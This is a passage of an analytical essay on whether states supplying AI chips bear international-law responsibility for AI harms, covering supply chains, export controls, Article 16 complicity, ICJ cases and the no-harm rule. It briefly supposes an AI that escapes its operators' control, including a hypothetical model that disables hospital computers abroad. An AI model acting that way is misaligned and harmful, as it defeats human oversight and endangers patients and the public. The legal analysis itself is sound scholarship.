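# The Responsibility of Chip-Supplying States for AI Risk

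## Who supplies AI chips, and what responsibility could mean

Developers of advanced AI need specialised chips. The firms that design and manufacture these chips, and those that build the machines used to make them, are mostly in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. The feared harm would usually come from someone else, often in another country, who uses the chips to build or run a dangerous system. This raises the questions, in international law and AI governance, of whether the suppliers' governments are responsible for that harm in any way and what an AI treaty could fairly require of them. *Enabler responsibility* is the responsibility a state bears because it supplies, or lets its firms supply, what others need to create a danger.

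Computing power matters because developers have made AI models more capable largely by running more calculations over text, images and other data during training. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that the computing used to train leading systems has doubled about every six months and grew by a factor of 350 million over 13 years. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. This presumption is rough because a large model may be harmless, but a large model is more likely than a small one to find flaws in software or give useful help with a pathogen.

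The dangers at issue are misuse, loss of control and accidents that cross borders. Misuse covers using a capable model for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In a loss of control, a system pursues goals its operators did not intend, and they cannot stop it. An accident might be a fault in a model that banks or hospitals in several countries depend on. The Paris Call, a declaration by governments and companies dated 9 November 2026, names misuse and loss of control and acknowledges that large-scale damage may cross borders (Government of the Netherlands, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026).

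Governments that want to reduce these dangers can control chips more easily than anything else in AI. Ansari describes computing power as detectable, because large training runs need buildings that draw a lot of electricity; excludable, because sellers can refuse a customer; and quantifiable, because an inspector with the right figures can count operations. Code and finished models are much harder to control, since thieves can copy them, and developers can share them, at almost no cost.

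The strength of this grip is disputed. Chatham House, in *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), argues that chips are not a permanent chokepoint, partly because smugglers get round the controls and partly because developers keep getting more out of the hardware they have. Its main example is the Chinese firm DeepSeek, which released a highly competitive model at far lower cost than its US rivals. The example offers limited support because DeepSeek still depended on American hardware. It used the H800, a chip that the American firm Nvidia had modified to stay under US limits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). Still, better methods do weaken the suppliers' power, and Ansari also thinks that the period in which a few places dominate chipmaking is coming to an end. If supplier states could no longer withhold anything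 important, they would bear little responsibility for AI risk.

### From a design file to a data centre

Nvidia, a Californian company, designs the H100, a processor released in 2022 for training and running large AI models. Newer Nvidia chips have surpassed it but go through much the same supply chain. Nvidia's engineers lay out the H100's about 80 billion transistors using design software, mostly from the American firms Synopsys and Cadence. Nvidia owns no chip factory, so it sends the finished design to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC).

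TSMC cannot print the chip's finest layers without machines from the Netherlands. A lithography machine projects the circuit pattern as light onto a silicon wafer coated with a light-sensitive chemical. The smallest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which air and glass absorb, so an EUV machine works in a vacuum and steers the light with mirrors. Only the Dutch company ASML sells these machines. It buys the mirrors from Zeiss in Germany and gets key parts of the light source from its subsidiary in San Diego. These parts and other American contributions give the US government leverage over Dutch exports of lithography machines.

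Fabrication, the making of the chip on the wafer, takes TSMC several months. The factory deposits a thin layer of material, prints a pattern on it by lithography, etches away the unwanted material and repeats the cycle many times. Besides lithography machines, TSMC relies on equipment from Applied Materials and Lam Research in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan. Japanese firms also make most of the light-sensitive chemicals used in printing the patterns.

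A processor this fast would sit idle if it had to wait for data from ordinary memory, so it uses high-bandwidth memory (HBM). SK Hynix, the South Korean firm that has led the HBM market, makes it by stacking memory chips and wiring them together vertically. TSMC then packages the chips by mounting the processor and the memory stacks side by side on a thin slice of silicon that carries signals between them. A manufacturer such as Foxconn, also Taiwanese, typically builds eight of these packages into one server, at plants in Taiwan, Mexico and elsewhere. The servers go to data centres in many countries, where the owner may rent them out over the internet to a customer in yet another country, who can use the chips without importing them.

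A *chokepoint state* is one whose firms control a step in chipmaking that firms elsewhere could not soon take over. The Netherlands is the clearest example. How far other states qualify depends on their firms' market shares and how quickly rivals could replace them. Taiwan fits the definition because of its role in chip production, but it has no seat at the United Nations and most governments do not recognise it as a state, so a treaty for chip suppliers would need a special way to bind it.

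### Export licences and the foreign direct product rule

An export licence is a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular buyer abroad. Most goods do not need one, but governments require licences for weapons and for *dual-use* goods, which have both civilian and military uses. AI chips are dual-use. The exporter's application names the buyer and the purpose, and officials approve the sale, refuse it or attach conditions.

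In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, administers export controls on chips. Its list of controlled items restricts chips largely according to their *total processing performance*, a measure of computing power. The bureau also keeps the Entity List, which names foreign firms and persons whose activities officials consider contrary to US security or foreign policy. Selling controlled items to them requires a licence. An *end-use control* depends on what the buyer will do with the goods, whatever their destination. Exporters must look out for warning signs, but a "knowledge" standard limits their liability for what a customer eventually does, which the Congressional Research Service identifies as a weakness in the system.

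Nvidia and ASML are private companies, and a state is not ordinarily responsible for everything its companies sell. But when a government licenses a sale, the approval is its own act, which bears directly on its responsibility. If the law requires no licence, the government can be faulted at most for not requiring one.

Countries usually control exports from their own territory, so the authorities in Taipei would normally decide whether TSMC may sell a chip from Taiwan to a buyer in China. Under the *foreign direct product rule*, the United States also claims control over certain goods made abroad if they meet two conditions. First, the goods must be the direct product of specified American technology or software, or come from a plant whose essential equipment is itself such a product. The second condition concerns their destination, which may be defined by country, firm or use. A Taiwanese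 chip made on American machines can therefore need a US licence even if it never enters the United States.

In 2020 the Bureau extended the rule to any firm in the world that used US technology, software or equipment to make chips for Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and chip company. Almost every advanced chip factory used American machines, so the change covered TSMC, which stopped taking Huawei's orders. In 2024 the Bureau extended the rule again, to chipmaking tools and more chips. Together with new limits on HBM, this brought South Korean firms operating in China under US export controls.

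With the Netherlands and Japan, the United States has relied more on negotiation. The Dutch government decides whether ASML may export a machine. Both countries agreed with the United States to bring their controls on chipmaking tools closer to the American ones, and the United States then exempted them from its 2024 rule on those tools. But the United States decides whether to grant that exemption, and the Dutch know this when they negotiate.

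Assigning duties by geography is complicated because the power to stop a sale may lie with a government other than the one where the chips are made, or with two governments at once. If responsibility follows that power, the United States is partly responsible for chips made in Taiwan. It is also partly responsible for the effects of its policy changes, which Chatham House complains leave the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan unable to plan.

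### Three meanings of responsibility

Suppose a private laboratory in a country that makes no chips buys several thousand H100s under a valid US licence. It trains a model and loses control of it, and the model disables hospital computers in a neighbouring country. The injured country's government looks for someone to hold responsible and notices that Nvidia, TSMC, SK Hynix and ASML all helped produce the chips.

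It might claim that the supplying states are liable for another state's wrong. The usual basis would be Article 16 of the ILC Articles, a text on state responsibility that the International Law Commission, a UN body of jurists, completed in 2001. Under Article 16, a state that gives *aid or assistance* to another state in committing a wrongful act can itself become responsible if it knows the circumstances. This would be hard to establish in the hospital case. The laboratory is private and the harm was an accident, so there may be no wrongful act by a state for the suppliers to have assisted, and no one in the Dutch or South Korean government knew what was coming.

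A state can breach a duty to prevent harm even if no other state has done anything wrong. Under the *no-harm rule* of customary international law, a state must use due diligence to stop activities under its jurisdiction from causing significant harm abroad. *Due diligence* means making reasonable efforts, given the risk and the state's capacity, and does not require the state to succeed. The laboratory's home state plainly owes this duty to its neighbour. It is less clear whether the supplier states do, because they had jurisdiction over the making and selling of the chips, but the dangerous training run took place elsewhere.

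Governments can also create a new duty and assign it to whichever states can carry it out. Outside the field of weapons, for example, European port authorities have agreed to inspect foreign ships for safety defects because the ships have to call at their harbours, even though their countries neither built nor registered them. An AI treaty could similarly require the Netherlands to keep a register of lithography machines, or the United States to check who ends up with large numbers of chips. The Dutch government could accept such a duty while correctly maintaining that it had done nothing wrong, and it would be at fault only if it later broke its promise.

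A state may thus have a treaty duty without being liable for anyone's past conduct, and many weak arguments about chips confuse the two. If ASML's machines were necessary for a disaster, the Netherlands would not necessarily be to blame, but it could still have a duty to help prevent the next one if it could do so at modest cost and others could not. The ability to prevent a disaster does not by itself determine who should pay for the work, or explain why buyers should trust a few suppliers with the power to refuse them.

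### The position in December 2026

No treaty in force gives chip suppliers duties for AI risk. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and has no provisions on chip exports. In April 2026, Ansari assessed that proposals for international agreements based on controlling computing power were still concepts or in early negotiation. Existing export controls on AI chips are national laws, which the governments that imposed them are free to loosen.

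The closest thing to a common position is the Paris Call, which is not legally binding. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states as the first to sign, including the Netherlands, and leaves the text open to others. The Dutch government's list, from a day later, has nine states, including Japan but not the United States or South Korea. By 23 November, French president Emmanuel Macron was counting 18 heads of state and government. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, objected that the declaration lacks enforcement power.

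The signatories affirm the responsibility of all actors in the AI ecosystem "based on their role in this ecosystem". This could matter to chip suppliers, since a state that licenses the export of lithography machines has a role in it. But the specific promises that follow concern policy makers, researchers and the developers of advanced models. None of them deals with chips or their export, and the Dutch list of company signatories does not include Nvidia, TSMC or ASML.

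Two weeks later, at an AI safety summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged governments to develop within a year a multilateral framework to manage AI risks, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). His proposals, set out in allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency and independent evaluation of advanced models, but not control of chip supply. Speaking to the Security Council the next day, he called for accountability from the companies that build AI systems, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so almost all of the year he asked for will fall under his successor.

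Participants in Barbados wanted more chips. They said that governments, businesses and philanthropies should set up shared regional pools of graphics processing units, the family of chips that includes the H100, so that every country has a basic level of computing power. Any treaty that asks suppliers to withhold chips will need the consent of governments that are asking for them.

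## Complicity: when a supplier answers for another state's wrongful act

No AI treaty is in force, so a government that wants to hold a chip supplier answerable for somebody else's AI has to argue from general international law. Article 16 of the ILC Articles is the rule closest to the ordinary idea of an accomplice. A state breaks it by helping another state commit an *internationally wrongful act*, which is conduct that legally counts as the second state's own and breaches its obligations under a treaty or custom. The ILC Articles have never become a treaty, but in 2007 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court for disputes between states, treated Article 16 as customary law, which binds states even if they have signed nothing.

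A state that breaks Article 16 is responsible for its own help, not for everything the other state did. *Aiding and Assisting* (Moynihan 2016), a study of military and counterterrorism cooperation, calls this ancillary responsibility. Under the International Law Commission's official commentary to its articles, a helper owes compensation only for the harm its own help caused. It does not have to compensate the victim for the wrongful act itself if that act would clearly have happened anyway. The injury can be attributed to both states if the act could not have happened without the help.

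### The licence as assistance

Aid or assistance is broad, though it excludes moral support. Moynihan includes weapons, intelligence, satellite phones, the use of airbases and financial support such as export credit guarantees. Processors for a military computer would easily qualify.

The assistance has to come from a state, however, and the sellers of AI chips are companies. Under the ILC Articles, a state answers for its national and local organs and for people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. Nvidia's shipments are therefore not the conduct of the United States, but the US government's decision to grant an export licence is. An injured state would have to argue that granting the licence was the assistance, since the chips could not lawfully have been exported without it. The ICJ has not yet decided whether granting a licence is enough.

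That argument is unavailable if the sale needed no licence. Moynihan reports the traditional view that Article 16 does not cover omissions, and Milanovic (2021), in *Intelligence Sharing in Multinational Military Operations and Complicity under International Law*, attributes the same view to the Commission. On this view, a government risks responsibility under Article 16 each time it approves a sale, but not if it lets its firms sell to anyone without a licence. This gives governments a perverse incentive not to require licences, which is a good reason not to base suppliers' duties on Article 16 alone. Duties to prevent harm, which a state can breach by doing nothing, may fill part of the gap.

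When a government goes beyond permitting a sale and insures the export, pays for it or sells the chips from its own stocks, the assistance is plainly its own. This is true even if the deal is commercial, because whatever a state organ does in its official capacity is an act of the state.

### A wrongful act by the buyer's government

The same problem of attribution arises with buyers. Most large buyers of AI chips are cloud companies and AI developers, whose conduct counts as a state's only in special cases, such as when the law gives the firm public powers or the firm carries out a government's instructions. State ownership alone is not enough. If a ministry rented processors from a private data centre and used them unlawfully, that use would be the state's own. But the supplier's government would have licensed a sale to the data centre, perhaps years earlier, and would usually know nothing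 about this customer.

Even a state that sells chips to another government is not complicit until that government uses them to commit a wrongful act. No general rule of international law forbids a state from training a very capable AI model or letting a company do so. This is the largest obstacle to applying Article 16 to the dangers of advanced AI, because the conduct people fear is mostly lawful until it causes harm.

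In the example of the private laboratory whose model disabled hospital computers, the home state may have committed a wrongful act by failing to regulate the laboratory, in breach of the no-harm rule. The supplier states helped the laboratory obtain computing power, but it is hard to see how this helped the government neglect its duty to supervise.

A treaty could change this without mentioning suppliers. If states agreed not to carry out training runs above a certain size and one of them broke the promise, any other party to the treaty that had knowingly supplied chips for the run could be responsible under Article 16. A supplier outside the treaty could not, because Article 16 applies only if the act would also have been wrongful had the helper committed it. Milanovic explains that the two states' obligations need the same content but not the same source. For example, if two states have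 promised in different treaties not to treat prisoners inhumanly, one can be complicit in the other's breach. The condition seldom matters for torture, genocide or attacks on civilians, because international law forbids every state to commit them. But if a treaty created a new rule about AI, the condition would protect any supplier that declined to join.

### How much the help must contribute

One passage of the Commission's commentary requires the assistance to contribute significantly to the wrongful act, but another allows that it may have contributed only to a minor degree. The two are easier to reconcile than they look, because the second concerns how much of the injury the assisting state must pay for. Moynihan prefers "significant", partly because the Commission wrote "significantly" in its 2011 commentary on a parallel rule for international organisations. Milanovic describes the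 requirement as a middle position in which the wrongful act need not have depended on the help, but trivial or incidental help does not count.

For chips, the requirement oddly spares the suppliers that are hardest to replace. TSMC cannot do without ASML's EUV machines, but a machine that the Dutch government licenses for Taiwan is used to make chips for phones, laptops and data centres all over the world, and any one government's wrongdoing would use a tiny share of its output. The licence helps a Taiwanese factory, which is many steps away from the wrong. A US licence to export several thousand finished processors to the ministry that will use them is much closer, even if the ministry could have bought slower chips elsewhere. Article 16 therefore does little to support the idea that a state is responsible because it controls a chokepoint.

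### Knowledge or intent

Article 16 requires that the assisting state have "knowledge of the circumstances of the internationally wrongful act". The Commission's commentary goes further, requiring that the state give its help "with a view to facilitating" the wrongful act and that the relevant officials intend this result. According to Milanovic, scholars and states broadly fall into two camps over this apparent contradiction, though the overwhelming majority of states have expressed no view on what Article 16 requires here.

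Whether complicity requires purpose or only knowledge matters greatly for commercial exports. Suppose a government licenses processors for a foreign air force solely to earn export revenue, knowing that the air force will use them to choose targets for strikes on civilians. The government is complicit if knowledge is enough, but not if it must have had the purpose of helping the strikes. If purpose is required, hardly any sale of AI chips could breach Article 16.

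The Commission drew the rule narrowly because states give each other money, equipment and training all the time, and it did not want them to bear the risk that a recipient would divert the aid to unlawful ends. Milanovic also stresses that too wide a rule would discourage useful cooperation, while too narrow a rule would permit sales of weapons to buyers who will use them on civilians. The main objection to an intent requirement is practical. According to a United Nations record of the Commission's debate on an earlier draft, one member argued that intent is very difficult to establish and should aggravate a state's responsibility rather than be a condition of it.

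Milanovic proposes a reading that brings the camps closer. A helping state would be at fault if its officials wanted the wrongful act to happen (direct intent), did not want it but knew that it would follow in the ordinary course of events (indirect intent), or deliberately avoided finding out something that would have given them this knowledge (wilful blindness).

This seems the best reading, because officials who know what a buyer will do and approve the sale anyway have accepted the result, whatever they hoped to gain. It is also consistent with the Commission's purpose, since a state would still not be responsible if a recipient secretly misused its aid. But the test is still hard to meet because it depends on what particular officials knew, believed or wanted.

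Export licensing rarely produces knowledge of that kind. Licensing officials estimate how likely a buyer is to misuse the chips or pass them on, and they approve many sales that carry some danger. If they think there is a one-in-five chance that a university will share its processors with a weapons laboratory, they are aware of a risk, which is not enough under Article 16. Some rules of humanitarian law and human rights law set a lower threshold. Milanovic finds that these rules can make a state responsible for knowingly running a risk of serious violations, and that they also cover help to armed groups. They apply to AI chips only where the feared harm would violate humanitarian or human rights law, which an accidental loss of control normally would not.

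### Serbia and the Srebrenica genocide

In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces captured the eastern Bosnian town of Srebrenica, which the UN Security Council had declared a safe area, and killed more than 7,000 Bosnian Muslim men and boys. Serbia, then part of the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia, had supported these forces for years with money, equipment and officers' pay. Bosnia had brought a case at the International Court of Justice in 1993. The international lawyers Nolte and Aust consider the rules on complicity too undeveloped to give a clear-cut answer about Serbia's involvement, among other cases.

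The ICJ ruled in 2007 that the killings at Srebrenica were genocide but not Serbia's own act, because the Bosnian Serb army was not an organ of the Serbian state and Serbia had not directed or controlled the massacre. The judges then asked whether Serbia had been complicit. The Genocide Convention has its own ban on complicity, which they interpreted using Article 16 even though the Bosnian Serb forces did not belong to another state. They held that an accomplice must at least know that the perpetrators intend to destroy the group.

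Bosnia lost its complicity claim by eleven votes to four. The judges had little doubt that the killers had used resources from Serbia's general policy of support. But the Bosnian Serb commanders had decided on the massacre only shortly before carrying it out, and the evidence did not establish beyond doubt that the authorities in Belgrade had supplied aid while clearly aware that genocide was imminent or under way. Serbia did breach its separate duty to prevent genocide, for which awareness of a serious risk was enough. The judges awarded no money for that breach because Bosnia had not shown that Serbia could have averted the massacre.

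The charge was exceptionally grave, so the judges demanded very strong proof. A claim about unlawful surveillance would not require proof that anyone intended to destroy a group. Still, the case is discouraging for anyone who hopes to hold chip suppliers complicit. Serbia gave years of military support to a force with a record of atrocities, but was not found complicit in the worst of them because the judges looked for evidence that it knew of that particular crime when it gave the help. A supplier that knows only that a government is repressive, or that its AI programme is reckless, has much less specific knowledge.

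### Nicaragua's case against Germany

In March 2024 Nicaragua sued Germany at the ICJ over German support for Israel during the war in Gaza. It accused Germany of failing to prevent genocide and of aiding breaches of the Genocide Convention and humanitarian law. Nicaragua asked for emergency orders requiring Germany to suspend military aid, including its authorisation of arms exports. The case resembles the situation of chip suppliers because it concerns licences for goods that companies may have made and sold.

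The ICJ refused Nicaragua's request for emergency orders by fifteen votes to one. Nicaragua had pointed out that Germany approved more than €326 million of military exports to Israel in 2023, over ten times the 2022 amount. Germany replied with details of its licensing, which the ICJ's *Alleged Breaches of Certain International Obligations* (2024) sets out. At least two ministries consider each application, and for every licence granted the government assesses whether there is a clear risk that the buyer would use the item in genocide, crimes against humanity or grave breaches of the Geneva Conventions. The monthly value of approved exports had fallen from about €200 million in October 2023 to about €1 million in March 2024, and 98 per cent of the licences since 7 October covered items such as helmets and communications equipment, which German law does not class as war weapons.

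The order leaves open whether Germany was complicit. The judges decided only that the circumstances did not then require emergency measures, and they refused Germany's request to remove the case from their list. They also reminded all states of their obligations when transferring arms to parties to an armed conflict. Treaties add further rules on such transfers. Ordinary AI chips are not arms, so the reminder does not directly apply to them.

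Germany's careful paperwork probably helped it at this early stage, and a chip-supplying state could likewise benefit from recording why it approved a sale. But the records could also hurt that state, because a licensing file that describes how a buyer has misused similar equipment may be the best evidence that the government knew what it was assisting.

The ICJ has not reached the substance of Nicaragua's complaint. Germany objected in October 2025 that the court should not hear the case, and the court held hearings on the objections from 7 to 10 September 2026. Germany argues, among other things, that it had no chance to respond before Nicaragua sued, so there was no legal dispute at that point, according to JURIST's *Germany denies breaching international obligations by supplying weapons to Israel* (2026). Law for Palestine's *Nicaragua v. Germany before the ICJ* (2026), a guide from a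 pro-Palestinian advocacy group, expects a ruling on the objections before February 2027. The ICJ had not announced one by early December 2026.

Germany's objection about Israel's absence matters most for chip suppliers. Under the *Monetary Gold* principle, named after a 1954 case, the ICJ will not decide a claim if it would first have to rule on whether an absent state acted lawfully, unless that state consents. Germany contends that its responsibility depends on whether Israel broke the law, and Israel is not a party. Nicaragua answers that the case is about Germany's own conduct and obligations, as Law for Palestine explains.

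The Commission expected this difficulty, since a state's responsibility for helping under Article 16 always depends on another state's wrongful act. If a government's AI system harmed another country, the ICJ could easily decline to hear that country's case against the United States or the Netherlands until the government that used the system agreed to take part. The principle stops the judges from deciding the case but does not make the help lawful. The injured country could still protest, demand compensation and press its accusation at the UN.

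### A licensed sale to an abusive ministry

Article 16 matters in practice when the buyer is a state body with a known record of abuse. Suppose an interior ministry uses face recognition to find members of an ethnic minority, whom the police then detain without trial. UN investigators have documented the practice, and the supplying state's diplomats have reported it home. The ministry orders 4,000 AI chips and writes in the licence application that it will use them to extend the system to three more provinces. The supplying state approves the licence because the exporter needs the business.

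Most of the obstacles are absent in this case. The licence is an official act, the ministry is an organ of the buyer's state, and mass detention on ethnic grounds violates human rights obligations that nearly every government has accepted. The application and the diplomats' reports show what the officials knew. Their commercial motive would excuse them only if Article 16 required them to act for the purpose of helping with the detentions. On Milanovic's reading, indirect intent would be enough.

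The claimant would still have to prove that the new chips made a significant difference, which would be difficult if the ministry already had ample computing power or used most of the shipment for tax records. Surveillance is also not unlawful in itself. If the ministry watched people but did not detain them, the claimant would have to show that the surveillance was arbitrary or broke some other rule. A claim would be easier to prove if the chips were sold to a military unit known for unlawful attacks, particularly during an armed conflict, when the rules that require only awareness of a risk may also apply.

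Governments sometimes publish evidence that they have the knowledge required for complicity. In October 2019 the US Bureau of Industry and Security added police authorities in Xinjiang, and several Chinese companies that make surveillance technology, to its Entity List for their part in repressing Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities. If the bureau later licensed processors for one of those police authorities to use in surveillance, the United States could hardly claim that it did not know about the repression.

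A supplier can reduce its risk of being held responsible. Moynihan advises governments to make thorough enquiries before helping, attach conditions, vet recipients and monitor what happens afterwards. A chip licence might forbid police use and allow inspections of the data centre. These conditions protect the supplier only if its officials have some reason to expect the recipient to obey them.

Complicity depends on what the officials knew when they approved the sale. If they discover the abuse a year after delivery, the original licence does not become complicity. But if they then license replacement processors, they would be giving new assistance with knowledge of the abuse.

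In the most serious cases, Article 41(2) also applies. It forbids every state to aid or assist in maintaining a situation created by a gross or systematic breach of a *peremptory norm*, a rule so fundamental that states cannot contract out of it. The usual examples are the bans on aggression, genocide, slavery, torture and apartheid. No peremptory norm forbids the development of dangerous AI. Unlike Article 16, Article 41(2) covers help given after the original breach. A state could therefore violate it by licensing chips for a computer system that another government uses to run an apartheid regime, even if the regime was decades old. The article contains no separate knowledge requirement, because the Commission found it hardly conceivable that a state would fail to notice a breach on this scale. Milanovic regards the rule as even more innovative than Article 16, so its exact reach is uncertain.

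### American pressure on Dutch and Taiwanese exports

The United States has pressed other governments to restrict their chip exports and claims control over many foreign-made chips through the foreign direct product rule. Under Article 17, a state that directs and controls another state in committing a wrongful act is responsible for it. Article 18 does the same for a state that coerces another. In both cases the dominant state is responsible for the wrongful act itself, whereas under Article 16 a state that helps another is responsible only for its help. Both articles also require the dominant state to know the circumstances of the act.

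The Commission set a very high threshold for direction and control. The dominant state must run the wrongful conduct, as Germany did when it controlled the Italian police in occupied Rome during the Second World War. Oversight and influence are not enough. Coercion means pressure that leaves the other government no effective choice. Serious economic pressure can qualify only if it makes obeying the law impossible.

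The threshold for coercion matters because governments describe the same pressure differently. After Romania destroyed an American company's oil facilities during the First World War, the United States argued that Britain had compelled Romania, its weaker ally, to do it. Britain replied that it had offered only persuasion and good counsel. Both governments accepted that a state that compels another may have to answer for the result.

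A Dutch refusal to let ASML sell a machine to China is not usually wrongful, since states have no general duty to export. China might argue that the refusal breaks World Trade Organization rules against export restrictions, and the Netherlands would probably invoke the exception for essential security interests. Even if China won, to hold the United States responsible as well it would have to show that the United States directed the decision or left the Netherlands no choice. American pressure has been strong, and the Netherlands risks wider US controls if it resists, but it runs its own licensing system and can still refuse American requests. The Netherlands could not escape responsibility by saying that it had followed instructions, because states have no defence of superior orders under international law.

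With Taiwan, the United States puts much of its pressure directly on companies. When it requires TSMC to get an American licence to supply Huawei, it is regulating a firm, not directing the government in Taipei. Articles 17 and 18 concern the conduct of another state, so Taiwan's disputed status would complicate any claim under them. If the United States licensed such a sale and the chips then helped another state commit a wrongful act, it would more naturally be accused of breaching Article 16 by granting the licence.

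The United States is also not responsible for a Taiwanese sale simply because it could have blocked the sale. International tribunals have refused to hold a dominant state responsible merely because it had a power that it did not use. While the Allies occupied Sicily, for example, the Italian authorities there requisitioned private property. A Franco-Italian commission held Italy responsible because no Allied authority had called for the requisition, even though the Allies could have intervened.

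## The no-harm rule: must a state prevent harm its exports make possible?

A state's failure to prevent harm matters more under the no-harm rule than under the law on complicity, since a state is not complicit in a wrong merely because it could have stopped it. The no-harm rule concerns what a government allows under its jurisdiction, so a state can break it by failing to regulate a private company. The rule could therefore fill the gap that Article 16 leaves when chips are sold without a licence. But judges developed it for smoke, river water and naval mines, where the danger arose on the responsible state's own territory. An exported chip usually becomes dangerous, if it ever does, in another state.

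### From smelter fumes to pulp mills

The no-harm rule goes back to a dispute over a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, a few miles north of the US border. Its sulphur dioxide drifted down the Columbia valley and damaged crops and trees in Washington State. Canada and the United States went to arbitrators, who decided in 1941 that no state may "use or permit the use of its territory" in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state, if there is clear and convincing evidence of the injury. A private company owned the smelter, but the arbitrators held Canada responsible and set limits on the emissions.

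*Corfu Channel*, which the ICJ decided in 1949, concerned naval mines rather than pollution. Two British warships had struck mines in Albanian waters, and dozens of sailors had died. The judges could not establish who had laid the mines, but they concluded that nobody could have laid them without Albania's knowledge and that Albania should have warned approaching ships. They held that every state has a duty not to knowingly let others use its territory for "acts contrary to the rights of other States".

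In *Pulp Mills* (2010), Argentina complained about two mills that Uruguay had authorised on the river along their border. The ICJ found that Uruguay had failed to inform Argentina properly beforehand, but not that it had allowed unlawful pollution. The court described prevention as a customary rule under which a state must use "all the means at its disposal" to avoid activities in its territory, or in any area under its jurisdiction, that cause significant damage to another state's environment. General international law also requires an environmental impact assessment if a planned industrial activity may do significant harm across a border. A state can break this duty without harming anyone. In 2015 the ICJ held that Costa Rica should have assessed a road it was building beside a Nicaraguan river, although Nicaragua had not proved significant damage.

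The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001) set out the rule in more detail. They are separate from the ILC Articles on state responsibility and cover lawful activities that carry a risk of significant harm abroad. "Significant" harm must be more than detectable but need not be serious. The state where the activity takes place must require prior authorisation, assess the risk, and notify and consult the states likely to be harmed. The UN General Assembly took note of the articles (Pemmaraju 2023, *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*), but governments have not made them a treaty. International judges still rely on the Commission's commentary when they explain due diligence.

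### How much care a state must take

*Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change*, the International Court of Justice's 2025 advisory opinion, gives the fullest recent account of due diligence. It is not binding but carries great authority. The judges considered foreseeability and severity together, requiring more of a state as the possible harm becomes more probable and more serious. The Commission likewise defined risk to include both a low probability of disastrous harm and a high probability of significant harm. Neither offered a formula, so a government cannot calculate whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe requires more care than near-certain but moderate damage.

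Foreseeability also depends on what officials ought to find out. States must seek the scientific information they need to judge a risk, as far as their means allow. Foreseeability is a much lower threshold than the knowledge Article 16 requires for complicity. An official who sees a one-in-five chance of misuse foresees the risk, but that would not be enough for complicity.

How much a state must do also depends on its capacity. A state with a developed economy and an experienced administration must do more than a poor one, and a government that lacks the resources to obtain or act on scientific information may not be at fault for failing to prevent harm. The ICJ also looks at how far a state can influence the people who might cause the harm. The Netherlands has wealth, skilled officials and legal authority over ASML, but it has much less influence over a laboratory on another continent that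 rents chips made with an ASML machine.

### States that sponsor deep-sea miners

In 2008 the small Pacific state of Nauru sponsored a company that wanted to explore the international seabed for lumps of metal-rich rock. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires private companies to have a state sponsor to work there. Nauru lacked the money and technology to mine for itself, and it feared that an accident could leave it owing more than it had. It proposed asking the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea what sponsors would be liable for. The International Seabed Authority, which administers the area, asked the chamber a more general version of the question.

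In *Responsibilities and obligations of States with respect to activities in the Area* (2011), the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that a sponsoring state does not guarantee that its contractor will obey the rules. That was reassuring for Nauru, but the ruling was also demanding, since a sponsor must "exercise best possible efforts". It is liable only if it failed to do so and the claimant proves that this failure caused the damage. If the sponsor did everything required of it and the contractor cannot pay, the victim bears the loss. The Chamber suggested a trust fund for such cases.

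To make its best efforts, the sponsor must pass laws, supervise the contractor, enforce the rules and keep them up to date. A private contract between the sponsor and the contractor is not enough, partly because outsiders could not check it. The sponsor must take more care when the work is riskier. Where the science is incomplete but there are "plausible indications of potential risks", a sponsor that disregards them breaches its duty.

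The Chamber refused to set a lower general standard for developing countries. It feared that companies from rich countries would set up subsidiaries in poor ones to escape strict rules, just as shipowners register vessels under flags of convenience. Chip-supplying states could face the same problem if one examined buyers carefully and another did not.

A sponsoring state is in a similar position to one that licenses exports. In both cases a private company needs a government's approval for an activity that may cause harm outside that government's territory. But the sponsored company must be a national of the sponsor or under its effective control, and the sponsor's authority continues throughout the work. The law of the sea convention also imposes the sponsor's duty expressly. The Netherlands has comparable authority over ASML, but not over the factory that buys ASML's machine or the developers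 who use the factory's chips. The opinion therefore gives good support to a duty to regulate exporters, but much less to a duty to control their customers.

### Licences to look for oil

Fossil fuels are a closer comparison, because coal and oil do most of their damage when a customer burns them, often in another country. The climate opinion covers governments that help bring these fuels to market. The judges held that a state's failure to protect the climate from greenhouse gases "may constitute an internationally wrongful act". They expressly included failures through fossil fuel production, consumption, "the granting of fossil fuel exploration licences or the provision of fossil fuel subsidies".

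The wrong is the state's breach of its own duties, not the emission of greenhouse gas. If a private oil company is involved, the state is responsible for failing to regulate it, without any need to attribute the company's conduct to the state. This avoids one of the main obstacles to a complicity claim against a chip-supplying state.

The International Court of Justice also rejected the argument that climate change has too many causes for the rule to apply. A state must consider how its activities combine with those of others, even if each would be insignificant alone. An injured state may bring a claim against one responsible state without pursuing the others.

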